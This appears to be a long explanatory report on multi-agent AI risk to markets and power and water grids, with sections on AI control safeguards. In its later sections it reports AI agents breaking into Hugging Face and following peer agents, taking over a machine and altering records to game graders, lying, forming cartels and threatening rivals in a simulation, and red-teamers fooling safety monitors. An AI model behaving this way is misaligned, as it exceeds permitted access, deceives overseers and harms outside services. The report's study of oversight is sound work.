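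False information can also spread quickly. If every agent that accepts a false message passes it to one new agent per round, the number of agents that have accepted it doubles each round and reaches a million in 20 rounds. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which harmful instructions, deliberately planted in one agent, spread at about this rate through a network of up to a million agents. But Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to limit at present. He also cautions that the agents in the Hugging Face case may have followed their peers so readily because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

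### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Two automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, set off a long outage in October 2025, according to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, and AWS updates the entries automatically. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect, so that the service can keep running if one copy fails.

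Late on October 19, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. When it started, it had correctly confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force. While it worked through its list, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then replaced the new plan with its own outdated one, which the other Enactor's clean-up deleted. That deletion removed every address for the database in AWS's northern Virginia region and left the records in a state that the automation could not repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

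Vaccaro describes this as two systems each working correctly. AWS calls it a latent defect, which seems fairer, because an Enactor relied on a check that could be out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. The failure still required both Enactors, since either one alone would have left the database with a usable address.

The database was unreachable from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until about 2:40 a.m., but the wider outage lasted almost twelve hours longer. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs the database to check in with each server every few minutes, so these check-ins lapsed while the database was down. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the renewals expired before it could finish them, and it put them back in the queue. Engineers got the system working again by limiting new work and restarting some of its machines.

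New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog of network settings left many of them without working connections. Automatic health checks treated some working equipment as faulty, took it out of service, and put it back when the next check succeeded. This constant switching overloaded the health checks, which removed still more capacity. Engineers turned off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m. AWS says the outage ended at 2:20 p.m. on October 20, about 14 and a half hours after it began, although some customers of its data-warehouse service were affected until early the next morning. During the outage, people phoning businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

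None of these programs was an AI agent. They followed fixed rules, which helped engineers reconstruct the sequence and design a correction. Agents whose choices vary from one run to the next could make that harder. But a capable agent might have questioned an instruction to delete every address for a major database, while the Enactor had no way to question it. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them, and is adding a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove.

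### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Financial markets have had automated traders long enough to provide two well-studied failures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings of the US securities and futures regulators on the first. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on May 6, 2010, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

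That rule is sensible as long as high volume means many willing buyers. That afternoon, high-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 27,000 contracts changed hands within seconds, while the traders' combined holdings grew by only about 200. The extra volume let the program sell faster even as real demand was disappearing. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Hammond and colleagues put the US stock market's loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m.

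Kirilenko and colleagues found from trading records that the high-speed traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. Together, they and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Much of the automation was therefore behaving as it did on any other day, which makes the crash a better precedent for an accidental swarm than a simple malfunction would be.

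A malfunction on August 1, 2012 cost the brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function was no longer notified when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

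Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. All eight servers now had the same fault, much as a bad update to a popular model could spread a fault to all the agents that run on it. Knight is otherwise a poor analogy for a swarm, because a single company owned all the machines and could have turned them off.

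### AI agents in markets and the limits of trading halts

Hammond and colleagues say AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars, and they worry that agents with similar strategies could all try to sell at once in response to the same signal. Some experiments are indirectly relevant. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices for the same goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Hammond and colleagues also describe an agent, trained by trial and error to make money, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

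Neither experiment produced a crash. Agents that align their prices in a calm market might also sell together in a falling market, but this is an inference, and selling shares under pressure differs in many ways from pricing goods.

Markets' main defence against a cascade is a trading halt. In the flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the index contract for five seconds. Its safeguard pauses trading when pending orders would push the price too far too quickly. It is aimed at chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Each such sale lowers the price and may set off the next. During the pause, traders can still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place, and an auction then sets a new starting price. The halt apparently worked by giving buyers time to come back, since the mutual fund's program,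 the original cause, went on selling until 2:51 p.m.

The halt covered only that one contract. Many individual shares and funds kept falling, and over 20,000 trades in more than 300 of them were made at prices at least 60% away from their prices a few minutes earlier. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits across markets. US regulators and exchanges soon began testing circuit breakers that halted trading in an individual security on every US market at once.

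Trading halts also respond to price changes rather than to their causes. A halt in one stock would not have stopped Knight from sending orders in the 153 others. Knight needed controls inside the company. The SEC found that it had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with those coming in, and no automatic stop when its total exposure passed a limit.

A pause may also achieve less with AI agents. It helped in 2010 because traders who had stepped back reconsidered, and some decided to buy. Agents that run on the same model and see the same prices may all repeat their earlier decisions. A halt also needs an operator with the power to impose it. An exchange can close its own market for five seconds, but agents that deal with one another through many companies' websites and payment systems usually have no such operator.

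## How could an error by AI agents spread through power and water networks?

Power grids have operators who can step in, unlike the open web, and those operators have so far given AI little authority to act alone. Most of the AI they use forecasts demand, looks for failing equipment or advises staff. An agent's error would usually have to get past a person or a conventional control system before it reached a pump or a power line. If it did, the physics of the network and the settings of its protective equipment would determine how far the damage spread.

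### What AI does in grids and water systems now

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, uses AI. ERCOT uses it to forecast, up to a week ahead, how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. It was also developing a tool to find the faulty data behind odd market prices. It lists tasks more directly involved in running the grid, such as advising operators in an emergency, only as possible uses. ERCOT says adoption has been slow, partly because it is hard to see how the models reach their answers.

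California has gone further, using a group of agents to review requests to take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. The California ISO, which runs the state's grid and oversees much of the western one, receives more than 700 new requests a day. Each night the agents check over 500 of the next day's outages in under eight minutes, and staff make the final decisions. Khuhro works for OATI, which sells the software, but the ISO's *2025 Year in Review* confirms that it began a pilot with OATI that year. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* quotes a description of the pilot as a way to find the right documents quickly, not to make predictions.

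Researchers are testing systems that come closer to operating the grid. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) describes eGridGPT, a system from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies that reads alarms, runs simulations and proposes steps such as changing the output of power plants. The operator approves or rejects each one. Argonne National Laboratory says its research system, GridMind, also advises operators rather than replacing them. But Kroposki next plans to fully automate the link between eGridGPT and a simulated copy of the grid, and he envisions more automation in future control rooms, especially in emergencies.

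AI controls some equipment directly. According to CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, some modern programmable logic controllers run small prediction models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a safe state. Rockwell Automation, a supplier of industrial controls, describes a pilot at a wastewater plant in which AI adjusted the air supply to the bacteria that break down waste, with little involvement from staff. These models each have a single task and are not agents.

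Water companies could connect more capable systems without much new equipment. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* reports that 93% of North American water utilities already have a central system for monitoring and control. But David Torres of Xylem Vue, which sells AI software to water utilities, told Water Today that utilities should not hand every decision to agents. In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and they say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

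### How an overload spreads

Suppose four identical power lines share 100 units of load, so that each carries 25. If one fails, its share moves to the other three, which then carry 33.3 each. What happens next depends on how much a line can carry before it fails too:

| Lines working | Load on each | If the limit is 32 | If the limit is 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | All hold | All hold |
| 3 | 33.3 | All fail | All hold |
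| 2 | 50 | None left | All fail |

If four power lines each carry 25 units and one fails, the other three must carry 33.3 units each. They can do this if each line has a limit of 35, and customers might never notice the failure. If the limit is 32, the remaining lines are overloaded and customers lose all power. Grid operators generally keep enough capacity in reserve to survive the loss of any single large component. This reserve gives less protection if an error removes two components at once, or leaves the grid one short without anyone realising.

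Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), applied the same idea to networks with thousands of nodes. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest route between them, and a node's load is the number of routes that pass through it. Each node can carry somewhat more than it does at the start:

capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

Here α is the spare capacity, equal to 0.28 and 0.40 in the two cases above. When a node fails, its traffic takes new routes and may overload other nodes, which then fail in turn until no more are overloaded. In a simulated network of about 5,000 nodes with α = 0.2, where a few nodes had far more links than the rest, the loss of one very busy node disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Random failures usually did little damage because most nodes carried little traffic. When every node had the same number of links, no cascade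 followed even with α as low as 0.05. A network that relies heavily on a few nodes is therefore fragile even if each node has a fair amount of spare capacity.

Electricity, however, divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties rather than taking the shortest route, so a failure may overload a distant line and leave a neighbouring one with nothing to carry. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared simple network measures with a simulation of power flow in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They found a correlation of only about 0.48 between the size of a blackout and the share of generators that became unreachable. An earlier network study had concluded that failures at lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage, but in the power-flow simulation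 they caused the smallest blackouts. Motter and Lai's model helps explain why cascades happen but is a poor guide to where a real grid would fail.

Power and water systems also depend on other networks, such as the one that carries their control signals. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; preprint of a 2010 paper in *Nature*) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node has a partner in the other network and fails if its partner fails or if it loses contact with the main body of its own network. When power stations fail, their partner computers fail too. This splits the computer network and disables more computers, which takes down more power stations.

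They found that two randomly connected networks need about 2.45 links per node to keep a large working part, compared with 1 for a single network. Their formula implies that, with four links per node, a single network falls apart only after random failures remove 75% of its nodes, while the linked pair collapses at about 39%. The pair also collapses abruptly, from about 31% of its nodes working to practically none.

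Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) argue in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* that failures in such models spread differently from those in real power and communication systems, and that closer coupling can reduce the risk. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports more mixed results. In networks derived from real grids, adding some connections cut one network's chance of a large cascade by 70%, because its neighbour could take some of the extra load, but adding too many increased the risk.

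How far an error spreads depends largely on what a station does when it loses contact with its control computer. Buldyrev and colleagues assume that the station fails, but a real pump may keep running on its last settings. Likewise, if an AI system fails, a plant that uses it only to run better can keep operating, but a plant that cannot run without it will stop.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

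On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in about half a minute. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that nearly 60 million people were affected and that restoring the last supplies took around 17 hours. AI did not cause the blackout. Ordinary controls and protective devices turned a local disturbance into a collapse, and AI agents would have to work alongside such devices.

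The trouble was excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators. Operators control voltage partly by managing reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Earlier that day, the Spanish and French operators had used an agreed procedure to calm oscillations in the grid. It worked, but it also reduced the power on some lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

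Several things that should have held the voltage down did not. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they didn't respond when the voltage rose. Some conventional plants failed to control the voltage as the rules required. Staff also had to connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

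At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected. This removed some of the equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts a second later. Disconnecting at high voltage protects a generator but makes the problem worse for those that remain, much as the agents in the earlier examples each acted sensibly but made the overall problem worse. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the blackout was complete at 12:33:29, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

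Both countries had systems that automatically cut off some customers when generation fell short. These systems activated, but cutting off customers does not lower a voltage that is too high. An emergency measure that works well against one kind of failure may therefore be useless against another.

The blackout also shows the limits of human supervision. Only 32 seconds passed between the first large loss and the end, too little time for anyone to approve each step. Reducing automation wouldn't obviously help, because slow manual switching was one of the causes. ENTSO-E's recommendations include dynamic voltage control, in which equipment automatically responds to voltage changes.

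### From an agent's mistake to physical harm

An agent's mistake can cause physical harm only if the agent has the authority to act, it takes a wrong action, the checks on that action then fail, and the network has too little in reserve to absorb the result. Most current systems don't have the authority to act, because they only give advice.

But advice can carry a lot of authority in practice. Suppose a grid operator's agents review 500 maintenance requests a night and wrongly approve one in a thousand, perhaps because they miss that two lines back each other up. They would make one such error every two nights. If staff catch 95% of these errors, one gets through about every 40 nights. If months of good results make the staff less careful and they catch only half, one gets through every four nights. CISA and its partners warn of this kind of overreliance and say operators may also lose the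 skills to run equipment without AI.

Khuhro notes that agents can test their own recommendations with conventional grid simulations, which calculate an action's physical effect regardless of the AI's reasons for it. This check doesn't rely on a person's attention, and it is probably a better safeguard than asking a second copy of the same model to review them. But the simulations still need accurate data. According to Khuhro, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that out-of-date data could lead agents to wrong answers and potentially to cascading failures.

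Most mistakes that got through would do no harm, because the grid usually has spare capacity. The harmful ones tend to come in extreme situations. Kroposki puts Texas's typical winter peak at 57 gigawatts and an extreme winter peak at 67, but demand reached 69 in the record cold of February 2021. Such weather also makes the other conditions more likely. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists extreme cases missing from an AI's training among the obstacles to using it in control rooms. Operators are also busiest then, and Kroposki mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. Multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions as if they were independent would therefore understate the risk.

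AI agents that share a model, and therefore its mistakes, could use up a power grid's reserve faster. If ten equal suppliers each forecast their customers' demand with a typical error of 3%, the combined forecast is typically off by just under 1% when the errors are unrelated, but by the full 3% when the suppliers all make the same error. On a grid with 60 gigawatts of demand, that is 1.8 gigawatts instead of about 0.6.

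A swarm might also affect a grid without a utility giving it any authority. Customers could let agents run their batteries, car chargers or data centres, and many of these agents might respond to the same price at the same moment. Small devices can affect a grid when many of them act together. In Spain, household solar units and other generators of less than one megawatt disconnected as the voltage rose, and ENTSO-E lists their loss among the factors that contributed to the blackout. Customers' agents seem the most likely way for an accidental swarm to disturb a grid, since no control room operator would have to approve their actions, but this is an inference from how other devices behave.

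Water systems usually allow more time to respond than power grids do. If a tank holds ten hours' supply, staff may have time to find a stopped pump before the taps run dry. Storage helps less against a wrong chemical dose, which travels with the water. Neighbouring utilities often have separate pipes, so one agent's error would probably reach several of them only through shared software or a power cut. Without backup power for the pumps, ten hours of storage would not have lasted through the longest outages in Spain and Portugal.

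### Gartner's forecast of a shutdown by 2028

*Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), a press release from the business research firm Gartner, predicts that this will happen by 2028. Gartner analyst Wam Voster thinks the next great failure may come from a flawed update or a misplaced decimal rather than from hackers. In the firm's example, a model misclassifies demand as instability and needlessly cuts off whole regions.

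The mechanism is believable, and a botched software update did ruinous damage at Knight Capital. The forecast is much harder to assess because Gartner gives no probability, doesn't explain how it chose the date, and reserves the fuller report for clients. It also doesn't define a shutdown, so a few hours' outage in one region might count as much as a national blackout. Even after a large failure, people might disagree about whether AI was to blame. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts took ten months to investigate the Iberian blackout and found no single root cause.

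Practitioners' accounts of their work also fit poorly with one of Gartner's premises, that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. In August 2025 ERCOT still listed real-time optimisation among the tasks that machine learning might one day help with. Choi describes an industry that puts reliability before innovation and has little data for training AI. However, Briefly's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* reports that some consultants expect such a failure sooner than Gartner does.

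Gartner's advice is sounder than its forecast. Gartner recommends testing changes on a simulated copy of the system, monitoring the AI so that staff can reverse bad changes, and giving authorised operators a way to override the AI. CISA and its partners recommend similar measures.

A national shutdown caused mainly by misconfigured AI seems unlikely by 2028, as long as AI in control rooms mostly gives advice. A smaller outage partly caused by a faulty model is much more likely, and Gartner's forecast is loose enough that the company could count it as a correct prediction. The risk would grow if operators adopted the kind of emergency automation Kroposki envisages, because the AI would have the most authority when reserves were lowest and staff had the least time to check its work.

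## What can developers and deployers do to keep many agents within bounds?

An operator that gave AI agents more authority over a grid or water system would depend partly on how well other companies had trained and contained them. Developers can train an agent before it starts work, limit what it can access and spend, monitor it while it runs, and stop it if it goes wrong. A company that deploys someone else's agents controls most of these steps, but usually not the training.

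OpenAI had to work on all of them at once after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful work, for the latest models the company meant to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company was restarting other research piece by piece as each part met stricter security rules. OpenAI was responding both to the break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards.

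### Training agents to stop and to distrust strangers

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on tasks they could not solve, and many took instructions from agents they knew nothing about. OpenAI is therefore changing what its training rewards. More of its graders, the programs that score an agent's work, now assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. They reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their task even when they find exposed passwords or other agents try to persuade them otherwise.

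There is good reason to think the old rewards encouraged agents to overstep their limits. In one training task, an agent had to set the time of a social media post, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. It is less clear how well the new training works, because OpenAI's August reports give no results for it. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. But they disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the cause is awareness, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

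Graders also have trouble telling good shortcuts from bad ones, because OpenAI often wants its agents to find quicker ways to do a task. Some agents in the July tests tried to erase or alter their own records to fool the grader, though none of the attempts OpenAI found changed the records its graders and monitors saw. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour still earns high rewards, adding another AI grader to catch it may only teach models to hide it better.

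Training agents to distrust others can also go too far. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, along with some business-specific training. When it left both out of a later model's training, the behaviour disappeared.

Written instructions can achieve some of the same effect with less effort. The 100-fold fall in OpenAI's repeat of the hacking test came from adding the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get, without retraining. But OpenAI ran this test itself, after the incident, knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for. It says the tendency to compromise outside systems "can" fall that far, which may describe the best case rather than the average. It also changed the instructions and the software together, so it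 is unclear which of them caused the fall.

### Limiting what agents can reach

Some agents will misbehave despite their training, and limiting their access reduces the harm they can do. OpenAI's agents could start their first message board without breaking into anything because the company had given many of them the same login to the software service that hosted it. OpenAI has since removed that service from the affected research environment. It now requires untrusted code to run in isolated virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls around them.

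The second layer helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose each layer fails to stop one escape attempt in 100, and 10,000 agents each try once. About 100 would get past a single layer, but only about one would get past two independent layers. If the same mistake opens both layers, about 100 would get past both.

An ordinary setup error connected Claude to the internet in the four cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic found. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have been online, but overlooked another set in which Claude also had internet access. It noticed the omission, and then the fourth case, only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so for a time it did not know which of its agents had been online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security,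 but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Isolation is also of limited use for agents that need the internet, as most commercial agents probably do. A deployer can still give each agent its own login, limit its access to what the task needs, and have someone approve risky steps. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can do some of the approving. It reviews actions that need extra permissions before they happen, and blocks risky ones or asks the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary as well. Such a reviewer would also miss harm from ordinary actions, such as thousands of agents sending permitted requests at once.

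### Finding out whose agent it is

Hugging Face had to fight off the agents without knowing whose they were. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that the victim in such cases sees the harmful traffic but not the account behind it. The company that hosts the agent's model has records of the account but cannot see what the agent does elsewhere.

One proposed method links an agent to the account it uses with its model's host. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, perhaps an invented reference number in a reply to a message. The agent passes the phrase to its model, so it ends up in the host's records. The authorised body then asks the host to search a short period of those records for the phrase and find the matching account. This worked almost every time in tests where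 the agent's owner was not trying to hide.

An owner who wants to hide could filter out odd phrases. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use features of the content that the agent needs for its work, such as a combination of topic and tone, and report that this withstood attempts at evasion. The method still works only if hosts keep searchable records and answer requests, and if the agent can be led to the planted content. It might have saved time in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection a week after the intrusion ended, but only if the search had included OpenAI's internal tests.

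An agent could also carry an identifier from the start. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how a unique identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. If thousands of payment agents began repeating their requests, a clearing service could see which firms or product they came from and contact the people responsible.

Identifiers do little good if nobody checks them. OpenAI's agents discovered the need for them on July 13, after one accidentally posted under another's name. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), 19 agents adopted digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages that day, but Wijk and colleagues found that one agent acted on a signature it had never verified. Online services would have to check identifiers and turn away or slow down agents without valid ones. Many services may be reluctant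 to do that to paying customers.

### Capping rates and budgets

Developers and deployers can cap an agent's requests, running time or spending without judging what it intends, which makes caps one of the better defences against an accidental overload. AWS engineers limited new work to get their server-management system running again in October 2025. Some evidence also supports limiting how long agents work, since the OpenAI agents most likely to join the message board were those that reasoned longest, some for far longer than the company's products allow. However, a tight limit also cuts off agents that would have solved a hard problem honestly.

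Caps on individual agents do not guarantee a safe total. If 1,000 agents may each send 100 requests a minute, they can overload a service that handles 50,000 a minute without any agent exceeding its limit. The message board caused a related problem for OpenAI by letting agents pool the computing power of tests that were supposed to be separate. An owner therefore needs a cap on the combined use of all its agents, and a shared service needs one on the combined use of all its customers. The service's cap matters more when the agents have many owners, because no owner knows how much the others are sending. That cap has to account for emergencies, when many customers may have good reason to send requests at once.

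### Monitoring agents as a group

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. Quick detectors run all the time and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and a smaller company might be unwilling to commit that much.

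OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in but, like its 100-fold result, this estimate is the company's own and benefits from hindsight. A new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same period.

False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, a first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found only the four cases Anthropic already knew about. If a reviewer wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless transcripts in a set of 9.2 million, people would have to check about 920 false leads alongside the four real ones.

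Outside testers have had some success against the monitors. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who played a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had, and concludes that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors the same way. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week test. OpenAI may have fixed some of them since.

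METR's conclusion about current models depends on those models continuing to reveal their plans in their reasoning. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence, but warns that an agent might learn to tamper with the systems that record such evidence. He wants companies to protect those systems as carefully as any other critical part of their security.

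Most monitoring also follows one agent at a time. Anderson says this fails when a harmful task is divided among several agents so that each part looks innocent. A monitor for groups would have to combine the agents' records and look for patterns, such as many agents contacting the same unfamiliar service. If the agents belong to many companies, it is unclear who could combine the records. Anderson also recommends using monitors from a different family of models, which might have prevented some of the trouble Wijk and colleagues had with their AI readers.

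### Who can stop a run

Monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on the alerts, and in June the staff on call at OpenAI let the test continue.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also defining more clearly which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In August, it was still developing a tool to halt every test of a given type at once, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

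OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected, so a severe case might continue for about an hour. This would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to gain broad control of Hugging Face's systems. Actual responses may take longer. In a case at OpenAI that Rein cites, the monitors flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. It is unclear whether that alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply.

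An hour is too long for some infrastructure, as Knight Capital's losses and the Iberian blackout showed. Agents with direct control over trading or power would need limits that take effect without waiting for a person. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause harm, so a company that relies on agents needs a way to continue the service without them.

### Reporting, undoing and testing at scale

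One company's rules cannot protect a service that many companies' agents use. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems, including ones for reporting incidents and reversing agents' actions. Reports from different victims could reveal that separate small problems had the same cause. The reporting system would have to cope with floods of false reports, some of which might come from agents, so the paper suggests requiring proof that a person is making the report.

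Rollbacks, which reverse an agent's actions, would suit cases such as a malfunctioning agent that makes incorrect payments. An experimental system by Patil and colleagues can return a model's working environment to an earlier saved state. A bank could plausibly do something similar by briefly holding agents' payments before making them final. Nobody can reverse a leak of private data or a wrong chemical dose in water that people have already drunk, so rollbacks are much more promising for finance and software than for power and water.

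Adoption is the main difficulty with these proposals. Developers and hosting companies would have to keep records and answer requests about them, deployers would have to register their agents, and banks and websites would have to check identifiers and build ways to reverse transactions. Each would be doing work that mostly benefits others. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that a regulator could require agents to identify themselves as non-human, but the services that agents use might achieve more by making identification a condition of access.

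Developers could also test large groups of agents before releasing a model. Anderson finds very little such testing in the reports companies publish with new models. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, he lists only the business competition in which Claude formed its cartels. Some results could well be reassuring. He cites Anthropic research in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as independent agents did with the same amount of computing, although he thinks coordination matters more in a real attack. No developer can test its agents with every rival's, so outside evaluators or the operators of large shared services would probably have to run tests that combine agents from different developers.

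### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in unusual detail that the company's own precautions are good enough. It concludes that misaligned behaviour by its models, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The report expresses less confidence in the safeguards for customers' use of the models, the kind of use that would affect a utility. It rates catastrophe as less likely from customers' use than from use inside Anthropic, but calls it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would prevent or limit the harm.

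METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared in October. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

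METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed. The review is still a poor basis for trusting agents with infrastructure. Its judgement rests on what models cannot yet do, so it becomes less reassuring each time they improve, and an outage that cut off one city's water for a day would probably not count as a catastrophe for its purposes.

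### Why these measures do not bind open-weight users

Someone who runs a modified open-weight model on their own computers can undo or ignore every measure described so far, because they control the model's training, permissions, budget and records. No developer or host can end the run. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run this way from their tracing method because no outside host has a record of them. Chan and colleagues leave open who should respond when such an agent causes an incident.

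Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, though, which can keep records and close accounts like any other host. Chocron and colleagues say that even malicious operators often choose hosted models because they are convenient and more capable. That could change as the models that people can run themselves get better. A determined user can remove any limit except those that others impose from outside, such as a bank's cap on incoming requests or a utility's barrier between the internet and its pumps.

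## What control is lost when model weights are released?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every safeguard that depends on its own servers. The only protections that remain in the weights are the refusals the model learned in training and the gaps in its knowledge.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The host's servers | Absent unless a new host adds its own |
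| Monitoring and account bans | The host's records | Absent on a private computer |
| Fixing a weakness | Control of the running model | Old copies keep the weakness |
| Withdrawal | Control of every copy | Impossible |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Users can remove them |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | Users may be able to supply it |

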